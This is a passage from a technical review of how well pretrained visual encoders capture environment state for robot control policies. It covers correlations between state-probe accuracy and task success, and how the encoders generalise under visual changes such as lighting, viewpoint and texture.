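*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) found that agents learned image-based sliding puzzles faster when probes recovered the puzzle's state more accurately. The correlation between probe accuracy and the number of steps needed to reach 80% success was −0.81. Using a larger pool of pictures reduced both probe accuracy and performance, so part of this correlation may reflect the number of pictures rather than differences between encoders. The result also concerns only learning speed, so it doesn't show whether a probe can predict performance after the environment changes.

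Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, tested nine pretrained encoders on simulated robot tasks. Their probes predicted the position, orientation, shape and material of each object, along with the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the position of its gripper. The researchers averaged the probe results into one score per encoder and correlated it with the success rate of a policy trained on that encoder.

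| Tasks | Correlation with full-state probe | Correlation with segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.691 | −0.268 |
| RoboCasa | 0.760 | 0.527 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.871 | −0.475 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.688 | 0.048 |
| Average | 0.753 | −0.042 |

Segmentation measures how well an encoder's features separate objects from their surroundings. Earlier researchers had proposed using it to choose encoders for robust manipulation, but here it was useful only in RoboCasa, a set of household tasks where finding objects is especially important. A probe of the whole state was more consistently useful.

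Each correlation is uncertain because it is based on only nine encoders. For the correlation of 0.688, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.93. The correlations have the same direction in all four sets of tasks, which makes the overall result more convincing than any single correlation, although the same encoders appear in all four. The probes are also given a box around each object, so unlike the policy, they don't have to find it in the scene.

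RoboCasa is the most relevant case for generalisation because its training and test scenes differ substantially. The correlation of 0.760 suggests that a probe can help to choose an encoder for new scenes, but it doesn't show which changes the policy will tolerate. An encoder that records lighting and materials scores higher on the probe, but would score lower on a paired-image test for responding to them. A policy using that encoder can still tolerate lighting changes if its head ignores the lighting, but neither test shows whether it does.

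Dong and colleagues trained five encoders to predict the state and choose actions at the same time. Success on MetaWorld rose for all five, for example from 0.671 to 0.743 for MoCo-v3 and from 0.767 to 0.795 for DINOv2. This is stronger evidence that state information helps than a correlation would be, because they changed the training and observed the effect. EIRLI's joint training was similar but had no true state labels, which are available from a simulator but not from ordinary images.

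### Pretrained encoders after a change

A pretrained encoder learns from a large collection of images or videos before robot training begins. Despite this varied training data, the best encoder still depends on the task. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, encoders trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs did well in MetaWorld, which has simple graphics. DINO encoders did well in RoboCasa, and R3M, which learned from videos of people handling objects, did well in SimplerEnv.

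The best pretrained representation can differ even between very similar tasks. Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026) found this in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, which compared encoders on two simulated tasks, putting a peg in a hole and pushing a book into a slot 3.5 millimetres too narrow for it. Theia, an encoder designed for robots, gave no clear improvement in simulation but was the best of the pretrained options for inserting real books. Masks that outlined the object in the gripper worked very well in one simulated task, but were less useful from a camera position where other objects blocked the view.

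The policies in these camera tests trained on images from each new viewpoint, so the results don't measure zero-shot transfer. They show that a representation's usefulness depends on what is visible to the camera, even when the policy has trained on that view. Kim and colleagues also gave policies the true locations of nearby contact surfaces. These locations were consistently useful, but estimates of them worked less well when objects blocked the view or real cameras added noise. The comparison shows that the policies could use contact information, but the vision system couldn't always supply it.

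Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how well pretrained encoders generalise in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict its environment. An earlier study found that they generalised worse than encoders trained from scratch. Its agents trained on 80% of the possible changes in features such as colour and position, and were tested on the remaining 20%. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) also tested kinds of change that were absent from training, such as a new table texture or driving in dark, foggy weather. Under these severe changes, the pretrained encoders did much better than the baseline.

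Both results can be right, because the experiments tested different things. An encoder trained from scratch can learn to handle a factor that varies throughout training, while knowledge from other images becomes more useful when a factor changes that did not vary in training. But in the comparison by Jones and colleagues, the pretrained encoders also received larger images than the baseline (224 by 224 pixels rather than 128 by 128) and had between 4 and 17 times as many parameters. In Procgen, higher resolution alone can improve scores on new levels, so pretraining may not account for all of the improvement.

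Jones and colleagues also compared frozen encoders with encoders that continued to learn, keeping the architecture and resolution constant. Updating only the last quarter of the layers gave the best average performance under the most extreme changes. Encoders that were less sensitive to altered images and retained more of their pretraining tended to produce agents that generalised better. This links a property of the representation to performance under a shift more directly than a training score can, but the evidence is fairly limited because it comes from three training runs per configuration in two environments.

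Sometimes a policy needs a better way to use pretrained features. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) notes that policies built on these features can still fail after a visible change in the scene. It trains the policy to focus on task-relevant features and reports that this helps under new lighting and backgrounds. If using the features differently improves the score, missing information can't entirely explain the original failure.

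The training images can also have a large effect on test scores. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) compares two policies for a real two-armed robot, with the same architecture, training data and procedure for choosing actions. One was trained with parts of its images corrupted. Under four kinds of visual change, that policy succeeded in 68.0% of attempts, against 15.3% for the other. This is strong evidence that corrupting images during training helps, but the success rates alone don't show what changed inside the network. The encoder may have become less sensitive to visual changes, or later layers may have learned to handle a representation that still varies with them. Comparing the two encoders on pairs of images, then training a new head on each, would help distinguish these explanations.
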